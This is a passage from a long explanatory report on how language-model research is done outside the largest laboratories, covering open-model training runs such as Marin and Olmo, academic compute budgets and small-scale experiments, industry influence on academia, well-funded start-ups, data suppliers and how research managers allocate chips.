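Training then went smoothly for two days. At about one trillion tokens, however, SmolLM3 was scoring lower than its predecessor, SmolLM2, had at the same point in training, even though SmolLM2 was smaller and had a worse data mix. SmolLM3's error curve looked normal, but the engineers noticed the problem because they had kept SmolLM2's intermediate checkpoints and could compare the two.

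The engineers had already tested nearly every other change, so they suspected tensor parallelism, a way of splitting each layer of a model across several chips. The code used the same random seed on every chip, which gave parts of the network related starting values when they should have been independent. The engineers fixed this with a few lines of code and restarted training from the beginning. The restart and debugging took 46,080 chip-hours, about a tenth of the project's 437,760. At $2 per chip-hour, the rate used for Olmo 3, the whole project would have cost about $875,000.

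Marin's developers also publish fixes that did not work, which can help others with the same problem decide what to try next. While they were training a 32-billion-parameter model, its error sometimes jumped suddenly. According to Marin's retrospective, they first tightened the limit on gradients, the signals that determine how each parameter should change. This did not solve the problem, so about 16,000 updates later they also began limiting the size of the updates.

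### What the work teaches

According to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), one person kept the Marin 32B run going on most days. On OpenEuroLLM's website, Thomas van Osch of the Dutch computing organisation SURF calls himself a "model babysitter" and describes the work from data preparation to reinforcement learning. Unlike most specialists at a large laboratory, developers on small teams see how a decision at one stage causes trouble at another, but they don't learn which faults appear only on tens of thousands of chips.

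Open teams can check each other's findings. Marin's developers reported that leaked GSM8K questions in their training data had not raised their model's score on that test. Ettinger and colleagues found the complete test in their own data and got a better score when they trained without the leaked material. Marin's explanation is that the leaked questions had a different format from the ones in the test. The second result makes it harder to dismiss the first as a quirk of one model.

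Marin also publishes forecasts before the results are in. Hall reports that the final error of a 129-billion-parameter model was within 1% of the team's prediction. Before training the 535-billion-parameter model, the team trained four smaller ones, using about 1% of the compute planned for the main run. These trials revealed abnormal gradients, so the team changed the training objective to keep the main run stable.

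Public checkpoints let researchers experiment on training runs they could not afford themselves. A student can take a half-trained Olmo, change the data for the next few billion tokens and measure the effect. Knowing the data matters just as much for research on reinforcement learning. Most of that research starts from open-weight models with secret pretraining data, which may include the test questions. Ettinger and colleagues explain that if it does, even meaningless rewards can appear to work as well as correct ones. Ai2 therefore released a set of reinforcement learning problems that it had checked against Olmo's training data.

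### Chips, donors and missing data

Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, puts the compute for Marin's largest run at about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is roughly three times the compute used for Llama 2 in 2023. The run uses 792 Nvidia chips in 11 systems. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5 implies about 50 to 125 times as many chips, though of an older type.

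Open projects have less compute, so they tend to reach each level of performance later. In *Post-Training in the Open*, Feuer (2026) estimates that Marin's newest finished model, Snowball, is 9 to 15 months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. The best open-weight models are also behind the best closed ones. Feuer, who works on post-training at Marin, attributes Snowball's lag to immature public reinforcement learning software and a shortage of good public data. Some newer companies get around these problems by buying private datasets and hiring large engineering teams, which Marin chose not to do.

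Fully open projects also depend on donors. The foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jen-Hsun Huang, and his wife Lori donated the compute for Marin's largest run, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Nvidia and the US National Science Foundation are backing a $152 million project at Ai2, which includes a new computing cluster. When Ai2 announced Farhadi's departure, its board chair, Bill Hilf, said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". GeekWire reports that Ai2's main funder now pays for individual proposals instead of providing an annual budget. According to The Decoder, the funder prefers applied AI to expensive model research.

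Developers at companies depend on an employer that can change its strategy. Hugging Face's list of open model families marks Meta's Llama with a gravestone. People can still use weights they have already downloaded, but nobody outside the company can train the next version on the same data.

When a company withholds a model's training data, others can adapt the model but cannot properly explain its behaviour. Licences also cause extra work. Ettinger and colleagues wanted to use SwallowMath, a public dataset written with Llama models, but Llama's licence restricted the dataset's use, so they rebuilt it with Qwen 3. In a short test, the rebuilt version improved mathematics scores by 18.5 points, compared with 16 for the original.

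### Do open recipes still resemble frontier practice?

Lambert argues for open models in *Farewell Ai2*. He regards Ai2's best work as research infrastructure, because a published recipe lets many people ask specific questions that Ai2 would never have time to answer. On a visit to a leading university, he heard many graduate students say they were building on Olmo. He argues that open research will always train the next generation, even if it remains behind what companies have built.

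Lambert also concedes that fully open post-training recipes are "about as far behind as they ever ..." and falling further behind. Large laboratories and open-weight companies are making rapid progress with newer methods, especially for training agents. Ai2 was slow to respond to reasoning models, and Lambert never got another big post-training project started there after Olmo 3. If he is right, a student who studies Olmo's post-training may learn a lot about methods that the leading companies have already replaced.

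Olmo 3 uses all its parameters on every token, whereas DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of theirs. Marin's current run and Ai2's new training software are reducing this difference. A bigger difference is that Olmo relies on answers from stronger models, which a laboratory training the strongest model of the day doesn't have. Olmo's reinforcement learning was also short. Even the 21-day extension used only about 8% as much chip time as the original 56 days of training.

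Open-model projects and large laboratories probably have more similar recipes for pretraining. Marin and the large laboratories both use small models to predict the results of large runs, and a bad random seed harms training at any scale. Microsoft evidently thinks the skills carry over, since it put the former Ai2 researchers to work on its own models. An Olmo developer's evidence about data mixes or training faults therefore deserves considerable weight, but their view of how far reinforcement learning can go deserves less, because Ai2 ran out of compute while reinforcement learning was still producing gains.

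Outsiders can't measure the resemblance directly while the leading recipes remain secret. The researchers who moved from Ai2 to Microsoft may soon be able to compare the two from experience, but they may not be free to publish what they find.

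## Studying language models in universities

A university research group usually has a professor, several PhD students and perhaps a postdoctoral researcher, who has finished a PhD and holds a temporary research post. The professor raises the money, recruits the students and suggests directions. The students write most of the code and run most of the experiments. They need papers to graduate and find a job, so a good project should be small enough for a few people to finish in months with the chips they have.

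### From a question to a paper

Suppose a PhD student suspects that language models make more arithmetic mistakes when a problem contains an irrelevant detail. She can add such details to a few thousand existing problems and compare several released models' scores with and without them, without training a model herself. If she wants to know whether the weakness comes from the pretraining data, she has to train models on different data, which costs far more.

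Research on finished models is much more common than research on pretraining. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,889 papers on foundation models (large general-purpose models, mostly language models) that eight leading conferences accepted from 2022 to 2024. Roughly three-quarters of the papers collected had a senior author in academia. About 49% dealt with finished models, for example how safe or efficient they are, 36% with post-training, and only 13% with pretraining. The researchers also surveyed 229 first authors, whose median project had four contributors and took 123 days.

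Professors may also have to write grant proposals. The US National Science Foundation funded 19% of proposals in fiscal year 2025, down from 26%, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026). At that rate, an average applicant writes about five proposals for each grant. In March 2026 the US Department of Energy opened a $293 million programme on AI for science and gave applicants about six weeks for the first phase. This short deadline favours universities that already have partners and administrative staff. Allen and Taufer, who are both professors, worry that their colleagues will study whatever is easiest to fund.

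Our student next has to choose her models. She can download open-weight ones and run them on the group's own chips, or pay a company by the token to use a closed one. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, used a language model to list every model in 74,029 papers on language processing. When they checked 100 of the papers by hand, the list was about 95% correct. Since 2023, 53.6% of papers have used an open-weight language model, 47.8% have used a closed one from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and many have used both.

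The most popular open-weight models have 7 or 8 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on a single chip. The largest K2-Horizon model would take up 750 gigabytes. Closed models are often stronger, and a group with no chips can use them, but students cannot look inside or retrain them.

Companies also withdraw their models. Dong and colleagues found that 71.6% of the papers with closed models relied on at least one version that its developer had retired or scheduled for retirement by June 2026. A third relied on one that had already shut down. In 1,348 papers every closed model was gone, so nobody can repeat those experiments through an official service. Only 14% of mentions gave the exact version. The two most-used closed models were GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now far behind the best, so even a 2024 paper that measured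 GPT-4 accurately may be a poor guide to what language models can do in late 2026.

When the experiments are done, the student writes them up and submits the paper to a conference, where other researchers, many of them students, review it without pay. A shortage of chips doesn't seem to be a common reason for rejection. At ICLR, the only conference in Hao and colleagues' sample that publishes its rejected papers, those papers had used somewhat less compute on average than the accepted ones, but the two distributions were very similar. Dong and colleagues warn that reviewers who expect results on the newest models may reject sound work on older ones. Reviewers also have more to read, and AI has made it easy to produce a plausible manuscript. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, call the resulting pressure on peer review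 unprecedented.

### How much compute universities have

The formula C = 6ND shows what a group can afford to train. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, it gives

6 × 10⁹ × (2 × 10¹⁰) = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

A run of about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP takes 83 hours on one H100 chip at a realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, about 40% of the chip's theoretical peak. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $170. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 69 million chip-hours and costs almost $140 million. That is a reasonable size for a frontier model, since Epoch AI's lowest figures for GPT-4.5 imply 86 million chip-hours.

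In a 2024 survey that Allen and Taufer cite, a typical academic AI researcher could use about four graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips used to train most models) at a time, and 85% of respondents had no budget to rent more from a cloud company. The median paper in Hao and colleagues' collection also used four GPUs.

Since then the chips have improved more than their number has grown. For *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), Chen, Bao and colleagues extracted the GPU details reported in 13,921 papers from three language-processing conferences, then multiplied the number of chips in each paper's largest set-up by the chip's theoretical speed. The median rose from 91 trillion operations per second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, equal to the rating of four A100s, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2020. Only 11.7% of the 2025 papers that gave a number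 of GPUs used nine or more.

Four A100 GPUs running at 40% of their rated speed would train the billion-parameter model in less than three days, but they would need more than 6,000 years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP.

These medians include papers by company researchers, who tend to have more chips. Only 38.5% of the papers gave both the type and number of chips used. Papers also tend to understate what a project used. When Hao and colleagues compared 140 papers with their authors' survey answers, 46% of the authors had used more GPUs than the paper reported and 15% had used fewer. Some had not counted experiments that did not appear in the final version.

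A few universities have far more. Researchers at Harvard's Kempner Institute have 384 H100s, 424 of the slightly newer H200s and 336 other GPUs, according to the institute's *Kempner AI Cluster*. If the work divided perfectly, the H100s and H200s could train the billion-parameter model in about six minutes, but they would need almost ten years for 10²⁶ FLOP. The University of Texas at Austin (2025) has acquired more than 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100.

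Other universities share machines. University at Buffalo's *Empire AI Beta now fully online* (2026) describes a $40 million system for universities in New York State. The state's governor calls it the most powerful academic research computer in the country. Columbia University, a member of the consortium, lists 288 Blackwell chips in the system. In August 2026, more than 300 projects were waiting to use them, which is less than one chip per project. In October, Georgia Tech (2026) opened Nexus, a supercomputer that the NSF helped to pay for, to researchers across the United States.

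Anyone whose university has no such machine can apply for time on national ones. The pilot of the National AI Research Resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, and in September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent version. But researchers at the most research-active universities made up about 71% of the users of the older national systems between 2014 and 2023 and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. Spending is also becoming less equal. Allen and Taufer report that research spending at the 90th percentile of US computing departments with PhD programmes rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in the latest year of data, while it stayed nearly flat at the 10th and 25th percentiles.

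Britain has moved faster. A government-commissioned evaluation of its AI Research Resource, which began with supercomputers in Cambridge and Bristol, counted 414 projects from 43 universities. It found enough capacity for everyone at first, but signs of a shortage as start-ups also received time. Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs*, reports that national facilities supply just under a third of the compute that British academics use. This is probably an overestimate, because the survey mostly reached people who already used the national machines.

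One team that studies video of everyday life has used 180,000 GPU-hours on the Bristol machine, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*. At the H100 speed above, this is 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly a third of what Meta used for Llama 2 in 2023. Some academics therefore work with far more than four GPUs. The best-supplied groups can now repeat much of what a large company did three years ago, though none has nearly enough compute to train a current frontier model.

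### How small tests can mislead

A group that can afford only small models has to hope that its results also hold for large ones. An invented example shows how they can fail to hold even when the student makes no mistakes and the results aren't due to chance.

Part of a model's prediction error will remain however long it trains, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest is the reducible error. Let C be training compute in units of 10¹⁸ FLOP, and suppose two training methods have these reducible errors:

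- method A: C^−0.050
- method B: 1.10 × C^−0.060

B starts out 10% worse but improves slightly faster. The student can afford 10²⁰ FLOP, so C is 100.

| Training compute | Method A | Method B | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 0.794 | 0.834 | A |
| 1.4 × 10²² FLOP | 0.621 | 0.621 | equal |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.398 | 0.364 | B |

The curves cross where C^0.010 = 1.10, so C = 1.10¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000 units. The student would correctly report that A is better at her scale, but a laboratory that used A for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would get a reducible error 9% higher than it could have had.

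She can do better by testing both methods at 10¹⁸ FLOP as well. B's disadvantage shrinks from 10% to 5% between the two sizes, so she could guess that B will eventually overtake A, but she can't say at what size. If chance made B's error at 10²⁰ FLOP 1% higher, she would calculate that the crossing is at 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP. If chance made it 1% lower, she would get 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, a factor of 76 less. To check, she would have to train models with both methods near the crossing, and each run would take about 100 days on four H100s. The Kempner Institute's H100s could in principle do each one in about a day.

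*Small-Scale Experiments*, by researchers at New York University and Meta, compared two places for a network's normalization layers, which keep its internal signals within a stable range. Pre-norm puts these layers before each main block of the network, and post-norm puts them after. The researchers trained about 1,500 models with between 4 and 134 million parameters, and pre-norm did better throughout that range. When they extrapolated to larger models, pre-norm stayed ahead if they assumed that both designs had the same irreducible error, which is the error that remains however large the model gets. If they let it differ between the designs, post-norm eventually overtook pre-norm. They preferred pre-norm because the evidence was strongest near the sizes they had tested, and because post-norm was harder to tune at every size.

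Tuning can also mislead a student who never extrapolates. The same researchers found that small models are much more sensitive than large ones to settings such as the learning rate. They could see no scaling law when they tried only four combinations of settings per model size, and needed 256 to get an accurate one. A student who compares two methods with the default settings may mostly be finding out which method those settings suit better.

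Studies can also mislead for reasons other than scale. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from privacy research. To find out whether a model memorises private text, researchers often fine-tune a finished model on that text several times over. This low-compute test exaggerates the risk, because a model in pretraining typically reads a document once and may soon forget it. Comparing public models takes even less compute, but the results can be hard to interpret. Newer models reach a given score with less compute, perhaps because of better network designs or because their training data looks more like the tests, and there is often too little public information to tell which.

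### What can be learned at small scale

Small experiments can still be useful. *Small-Scale Experiments* argues that they have a bad reputation mainly because few people tune them properly, and that proper tuning takes little compute. If data grows in proportion to model size, one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million, or 65,536 with 4 million. The normalization study used about as much compute as five runs with a billion parameters. At 83 H100-hours per run, that would be roughly four days on four H100s, for a question that originally took the field nearly three years to answer.

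Theory helped to settle the question of where to place normalization in a transformer the first time it came up. In 2020 Xiong and colleagues showed mathematically that pre-norm, which places normalization before each sublayer, gives better-behaved gradients at the start of training. Researchers can write a proof like this without a computing cluster, but someone still has to check that its assumptions fit real networks.

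Evaluation doesn't require training either. Running a model takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, compared with 6 for training. An 8-billion-parameter model uses 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to process 100 million tokens. That takes a little over an hour on one H100, or somewhat longer in practice because chips generate text less efficiently. Our student could finish her arithmetic tests in a weekend. Designing a fair test and noticing when its questions have leaked into the training data mostly take thought.

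University researchers can also study interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a network. A student can change one internal signal of an open-weight model, see how its answers change, and learn something about a model that cost millions of dollars to train. Dong and colleagues counted 4,605 papers that used open-weight models of 70 billion parameters, so this work is not limited to toy models. Researchers can still only guess whether a mechanism found in one model also exists in a larger, closed one.

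Research on training data is harder. *Small-Scale Experiments* explains that two models with the same prediction error generally have the same abilities only if they trained on the same data, so a student cannot tell from error alone which dataset is better. The paper therefore limits its advice to changes in the model. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and Lyu (2025) are more hopeful. They found that researchers often misjudge datasets because they train every small model with identical settings, which suit some datasets better than others. When they lowered the learning rate of the small models, the ranking of 23 data recipes agreed closely with the results of large, fully tuned runs. However, König and colleagues cite other work in which such predictions failed once the rest of the training recipe changed.

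Research with little compute can still be influential. Chen and colleagues report that, between 2020 and 2023, the 20% of papers with the most GPU capacity had 84–90% of all the capacity but received only 27–32% of the citations. Papers with ten times as much capacity ranked about 3.5 percentile points higher in citations. But citations mostly measure what other academics find useful, and may be a poor measure of what improves a frontier model.

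Chesterman and Loy think universities should stop trying to compete at the frontier and instead judge the quality of research, track where results come from and whether others can reproduce them, and act as a counterweight to private interests. Universities are well placed to do this because they aren't selling the models. But they would need lasting access to those models, which companies now grant and withdraw as they please. The advice also seems to underestimate what universities can contribute to training methods. Marin began at Stanford, and a well-tuned study with small models can settle a real design question.

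### How industry influences academic research

Companies employ many former academics, write papers with current ones and own the largest computing clusters. If academics adapted to these companies, they might end up studying the same questions as company laboratories. Houssard (2025) tested this in *Towards Industrial Convergence* by comparing papers and their code. He selected about 9,250 papers in four areas, including language processing and computer vision, from Papers with Code, a website that linked papers to their software. He identified the authors' employers from a publication database and the addresses printed on the papers. About 79.5% of the papers came from purely academic or other public teams, 5% from purely industrial ones and 15.5% from mixed ones.

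Houssard measured the range of topics with Shannon entropy, which is high when papers are spread evenly over many subjects. Large groups of papers tend to cover more subjects, so he repeatedly drew samples of equal size and averaged the results. Academic papers were more diverse in all four areas. He also measured how unusual each paper's combination of topics was by comparing it with randomly reshuffled combinations. Papers with at least one industrial author had more conventional combinations, and papers by mixed teams were similar in this respect to those by purely industrial teams.

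Mixed teams' publishing habits also fell between those of academic and industrial teams, or close to those of industry. Among academic papers, 23.2% went from preprint to full publication, compared with 14.3% for mixed teams and 4.7% for industrial ones. Companies put more work into presenting their code, with more examples and documentation. Among 100 popular code projects from each side, those with an industrial author averaged 29 main contributors and the academic ones 17. Purely academic papers received more citations than purely industrial ones, industrial code was more popular on the software-sharing site GitHub, and mixed teams did well on both measures.

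Houssard concludes that academic norms have survived in purely academic teams, and that industry's influence comes through collaboration. Academics who work with a company gain resources and attention but seem to give up some freedom to choose their topics. The data also fit a simpler account, in which companies seek out academics who already work on the topics they care about. Distinguishing between the two would require following the same academics before and after they started collaborating. The study also leaves out papers without public code, which probably include much of what the large laboratories consider important.

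### Where new PhDs go

The number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose by 22% between 2022 and 2024, from 362 to 442. Stanford HAI reports that all of the growth went to academia, after a decade in which new graduates had mostly gone into industry. The counts in its chart show that academia took most of it, 66 of the 80 additional graduates:

| First job | 2022 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
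| Academia | 79 | 145 | +66 |
| Industry | 280 | 288 | +8 |
| Government | 3 | 9 | +6 |
| Total | 362 | 442 | +80 |

Industry, which usually pays much more, still hired about twice as many of the 2024 graduates as academia did. The number it hired hardly changed, but its share fell from 77% to 65%, although Stanford HAI describes the share as flat. The 2024 share is 63% if the total includes people who were unemployed, self-employed or in other situations.

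The figures come from the Taulbee Survey, an annual survey of computing departments, and cover only a few hundred people. They don't show whether graduates wanted academic jobs more than before or found jobs in industry harder to get. The chart also puts professors and postdoctoral researchers in one category. A postdoctoral post typically lasts a year or two, so some of the 145 who stayed in academia in 2024 may already be working for a company.

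## Founding start-ups and managing research

Experienced researchers have been leaving large laboratories to found companies, and some have raised more than a billion dollars before having a product. TechCentral.ie's *Top researchers leave tech giants to launch their own start-ups* (2026) attributes the trend to the laboratories' commercial goals, which leave less room to explore, and to investors' belief that people who have worked there know what works at scale.

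Founders, like research managers at large laboratories, decide what other people work on and how much compute they get. What a start-up's researchers learn depends mainly on whether the company trains its own models, builds on someone else's or sells to the laboratories.

### Start-ups that train their own models

Journalists call the best-funded of these companies "neolabs". Most of them pursue a method or product that their founders think the large laboratories have neglected.

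| | Ineffable Intelligence | Discovery Loop | Thinking Machines Lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started | November 2025 | August 2026 | February 2025 |
| Led by | David Silver, from Google DeepMind | Jeff Dean, from Google | Mira Murati, from OpenAI |
| Seed funding | $1.1 billion | $1.2 billion | $2 billion |
| Valuation at the time | $5 billion | undisclosed | $12 billion |
| Main bet | reinforcement learning | automated experiments | models that customers can adapt |

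Silver's London company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to reach superintelligence through trial and error. In September 2026 it named six more "cofounders". *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) describes their careers. Four came from DeepMind, and three of those had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a 2019 system that beat the best human players at the video game StarCraft II. The fifth had been head of research at the AI company InstaDeep, and the sixth was a partner at a venture capital firm that had invested in Ineffable. The company seems to use the title of cofounder loosely, since all six received it months after the company had raised its money, while Geordie Rose, the entrepreneur who registered the company, doesn't count as one.

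StarCraft suits reinforcement learning because a program can play an enormous number of matches and the game always shows who won. Few problems outside games can be scored so easily and reliably. If Ineffable's researchers find a way around this, they will know something about learning from experience that is hard to discover at a company whose models start from human text. Failure would teach them where the method stops working, but they may not share that with any outsiders except investors.

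Dean founded Discovery Loop with three colleagues from Google. Kumar (2026), in *Four top Google AI researchers form new startup*, reports that Dean joined Google in 1999 as its 30th employee and built much of its search infrastructure with Sanjay Ghemawat, who is also a founder of Discovery Loop. The other two founders are Quoc Le, a founding member of the Google Brain research team, and Oriol Vinyals of DeepMind. The four want AI to run thousands of experiments at once, including experiments on how to build better AI. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is among the investors.

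The company had 43 staff by December, according to *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026). The team began by writing its own systems for storing files, tracking code changes, scheduling cluster jobs and directing coding agents. A new employee at Google would normally find these already in place. Building them takes time, but it lets a small team record every experiment in a form that agents can use.

Dean reports more than 5,000 "automated improvement loops", in which agents try to improve the company's models or infrastructure. That is about 42 a day since the launch, or roughly one a day for each current employee. He doesn't explain how large a loop is or how many improved anything, so the number is weak evidence of progress.

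Thinking Machines Lab has the longest record of the three. Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer, and her chief scientist, John Schulman, was one of OpenAI's founders and led the development of ChatGPT, according to Fortune (2025). The company's first product was Tinker, a tool for fine-tuning other developers' open models. In July 2026 the company released its own model, which Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) describes as a mixture-of-experts model with 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active for each token. The model was trained on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video.

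With the active parameters, the formula C = 6ND gives Inkling's pretraining compute:

6 × (41 × 10⁹) × (45 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This is about four times the compute for Marin's largest run and a ninth of 10²⁶ FLOP, a reasonable size for a frontier model. At the H100 speed and price used for university clusters above, pretraining would take 7.7 million chip-hours and cost about $15 million. The actual cost was probably higher, because mixture-of-experts models tend to use chips less efficiently and the estimate leaves out post-training and experiments. Even so, pretraining this model would have used only around 1% of the $2 billion the company had raised.

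Researchers at such a company can see the whole of training, as members of a small open-model team can, but they have much more compute. The company also devotes a larger share of its compute to research than a large laboratory does. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, point out that many neolabs have no customers, whereas established laboratories must divide their chips between research, training and customers. In a podcast interview in November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, similarly argued that the large companies' lead in research compute over his own start-up, Safe Superintelligence, is smaller than their total spending suggests.

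The lead is still large. If Discovery Loop spent its whole seed round on chips for one year, it would still spend less than a third of what Anthropic spent on R&D compute in 2025. Kahn and Goldman add that chip makers give priority to their biggest buyers, so even a start-up with enough money may have trouble getting the chips it wants. However, Dean writes that his team already runs experiments on a scale comparable to much larger organizations. That could be true of the number of experiments or the compute per person even if it isn't true of the largest run.

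### Keeping a founding team together

Thinking Machines Lab has lost four of its six founders. Andrew Tulloch went to Meta in late 2025. Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026, and the two companies gave conflicting accounts of how Zoph's job ended. Lilian Weng left in July and also rejoined OpenAI. The American Bazaar, citing Business Insider, counts about 13 departures, around a third of the wider founding team, although hiring had brought total staff to more than 150.

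Money seems to be the main reason for these departures. Some founding members received offers worth hundreds of millions of dollars over several years. A start-up can offer shares that might one day be worth more, but an employee can't easily sell them. A former OpenAI researcher who knew people at the company told Kahn and Goldman that pay was the biggest factor in the January departures, though an unclear product plan had also frustrated some staff.

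Weng gave a different reason. She wrote to colleagues that she had been ill more often and more severely in the previous seven months than ever before (Ramesh, 2026, *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines to rejoin OpenAI amid health struggles*). She had felt guilty about taking sick leave while the company was rushing to finish Inkling. At OpenAI she now leads a research team on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to develop its successors. The subject is at least as ambitious as anything she did at the start-up, but she does not have to raise the money for it.

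When someone leaves a small company, it can lose most of what it knows about one part of training, and the departure can also worry investors. The Decoder reported in January that backers had become uneasy while Murati was seeking a valuation of $50 billion. By September the valuation under discussion was at least $40 billion, more than three times the seed-round valuation. In November the company was still preparing to raise about $5 billion, according to Стаценко's *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*.

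### Building on another company's model

Many start-ups write software that directs an existing large model, or fine-tune one for a particular kind of customer, and never train a large model themselves. The investment firm Bridgewater uses the fine-tuning service Tinker to improve models' performance on financial tasks. Fine-tuning has also become much easier to automate. In a demonstration by Thinking Machines Lab, the model Inkling wrote and ran its own fine-tuning job to produce a version of itself that never uses the letter "e".

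Physical Superintelligence (PSI) is a recent example of a start-up that directs a model made by another company. In November 2026 it proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) describes a research system that the company developed and ran on its own infrastructure, using a non-public Anthropic model. Swayne's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that the system found the proof on the third day of its run.

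The conjecture concerns a polynomial p of degree d whose n inputs are each 0 or 1 and whose value always lies between 0 and 1. An input's influence measures how much p changes, on average, when that input flips. Under the conjecture, as stated in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026), if p has constant variance, so that it doesn't stay close to a single value, then at least one input has influence of at least 1/poly(d). The largest influence can therefore shrink no faster than a fixed power of 1/d, however many inputs there are.

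Such polynomials describe quantum computers, because if a quantum algorithm reads its input T times, its probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial of degree at most 2T. An ordinary computer can repeatedly find and read an influential part of the input until the answer is nearly settled. Aaronson and Ambainis had already proved that if their conjecture is true, quantum computers have at most a polynomial advantage, counted in reads of the input, for yes-or-no questions on most inputs. Aaronson notes that most researchers hadn't expected a larger advantage.

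PSI published a complete version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so nobody has to trust the company or its model. It is harder to tell how much credit belongs to the model and how much to PSI's system. That would require giving the same model the same problem without the system, then running the system with a weaker model. PSI's researchers are well placed to run these tests, which would help show how much a good research system adds.

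Staff at PSI know what an unreleased Anthropic model can do on at least one very hard task, so they know more about its abilities than most academics and even researchers at rival laboratories. They may know nothing about its training data or how its developers improved it. They also depend on Anthropic for access, and Anthropic could withdraw the model or build a similar research system itself.

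### Selling to the laboratories

Other start-ups sell material for training and testing models. Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor pay people, often specialists, to write questions, answers and grading guides. Some newer companies sell training environments, which are software containing tasks, the tools a model may use and a program that scores the result. Evaluation companies write tests or run them for a laboratory.

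An environment is useful only if its tasks have the right difficulty. Many reinforcement learning methods have a model attempt each task several times and learn from the difference between its better and worse attempts. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, there is nothing to learn. Suppose a model makes eight independent attempts and succeeds with probability p each time. The chance of getting a mixture of successes and failures is

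1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

This is 99% when p is one half, 57% when p is 10%, and 8% when p is 1% or 99%. As models improve, ideal tasks can therefore become nearly useless within months, and the laboratory asks for harder ones.

A supplier's researchers can infer a good deal from such requests. If three laboratories stop buying week-long programming tasks because their models already solve them, the supplier learns something about the unreleased models of all three, while each laboratory's staff know this only about their own. But the supplier sees little of the training itself, and may never find out whether the laboratory used its tasks or whether they improved the final model.

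Suppliers also need their customers to trust them with these clues. After Meta bought nearly half of Scale AI in June 2025, OpenAI phased out its work with Scale. Founders outside the data business face the same problem. Recursive Intelligence makes AI tools for chip design, and its founders expected chip manufacturers to prefer a neutral partner to a competitor such as Google, according to TechCentral.ie. Neutrality matters even more for an evaluation company, because a laboratory that pays for a test may not want an unflattering result published.

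### What a research manager decides

Research managers at a large laboratory start by choosing research directions. They might have to decide whether the next model needs a larger pretraining run or more reinforcement learning, months before anyone can know the answer. A large company can usually afford to try both. Silver has much less freedom to do so, because investors funded him specifically for reinforcement learning.

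The managers then divide the compute. In a 2025 podcast interview, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described how his company does this. Senior executives split the chips between research and products, and the chief scientist and head of research divide the research share among projects. A small team then moves chips from projects that are ending to new ones. Brockman found the process painful because so many requests are for good ideas.

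In an invented example, a research manager has 8,000 chips to share among three teams that have asked for 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000. Cutting every request by a third would stay within the supply, but the largest team's experiments would then take twelve weeks instead of eight, and the recipe for the main run is due in ten. The manager could give that team 4,000 chips, just enough to finish on time, and leave the others with 57% of what they asked for. Or the manager could cancel the largest team's project and fully fund the other two, with 1,000 chips to spare. Either choice may be better than an equal cut, though the teams that lose chips will probably disagree.

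Public promises are a poor guide to how laboratories allocate compute. In July 2023 OpenAI committed a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control superintelligent AI. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute.

Hiring also shapes research, because people tend to work on what they are good at. Dean's team held more than 400 in-person interviews, roughly ten for each person it now employs, and he looks for people who can work on many kinds of problem. Reporting lines matter too. When Zoph returned to OpenAI, he reported to Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications, rather than to Mark Chen, the head of research. Kahn and Goldman suggest that he and his colleagues may have wanted to work closer to products, but they also quote a former employee's theory that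 Simo saw a chance to disrupt a rival's fundraising.

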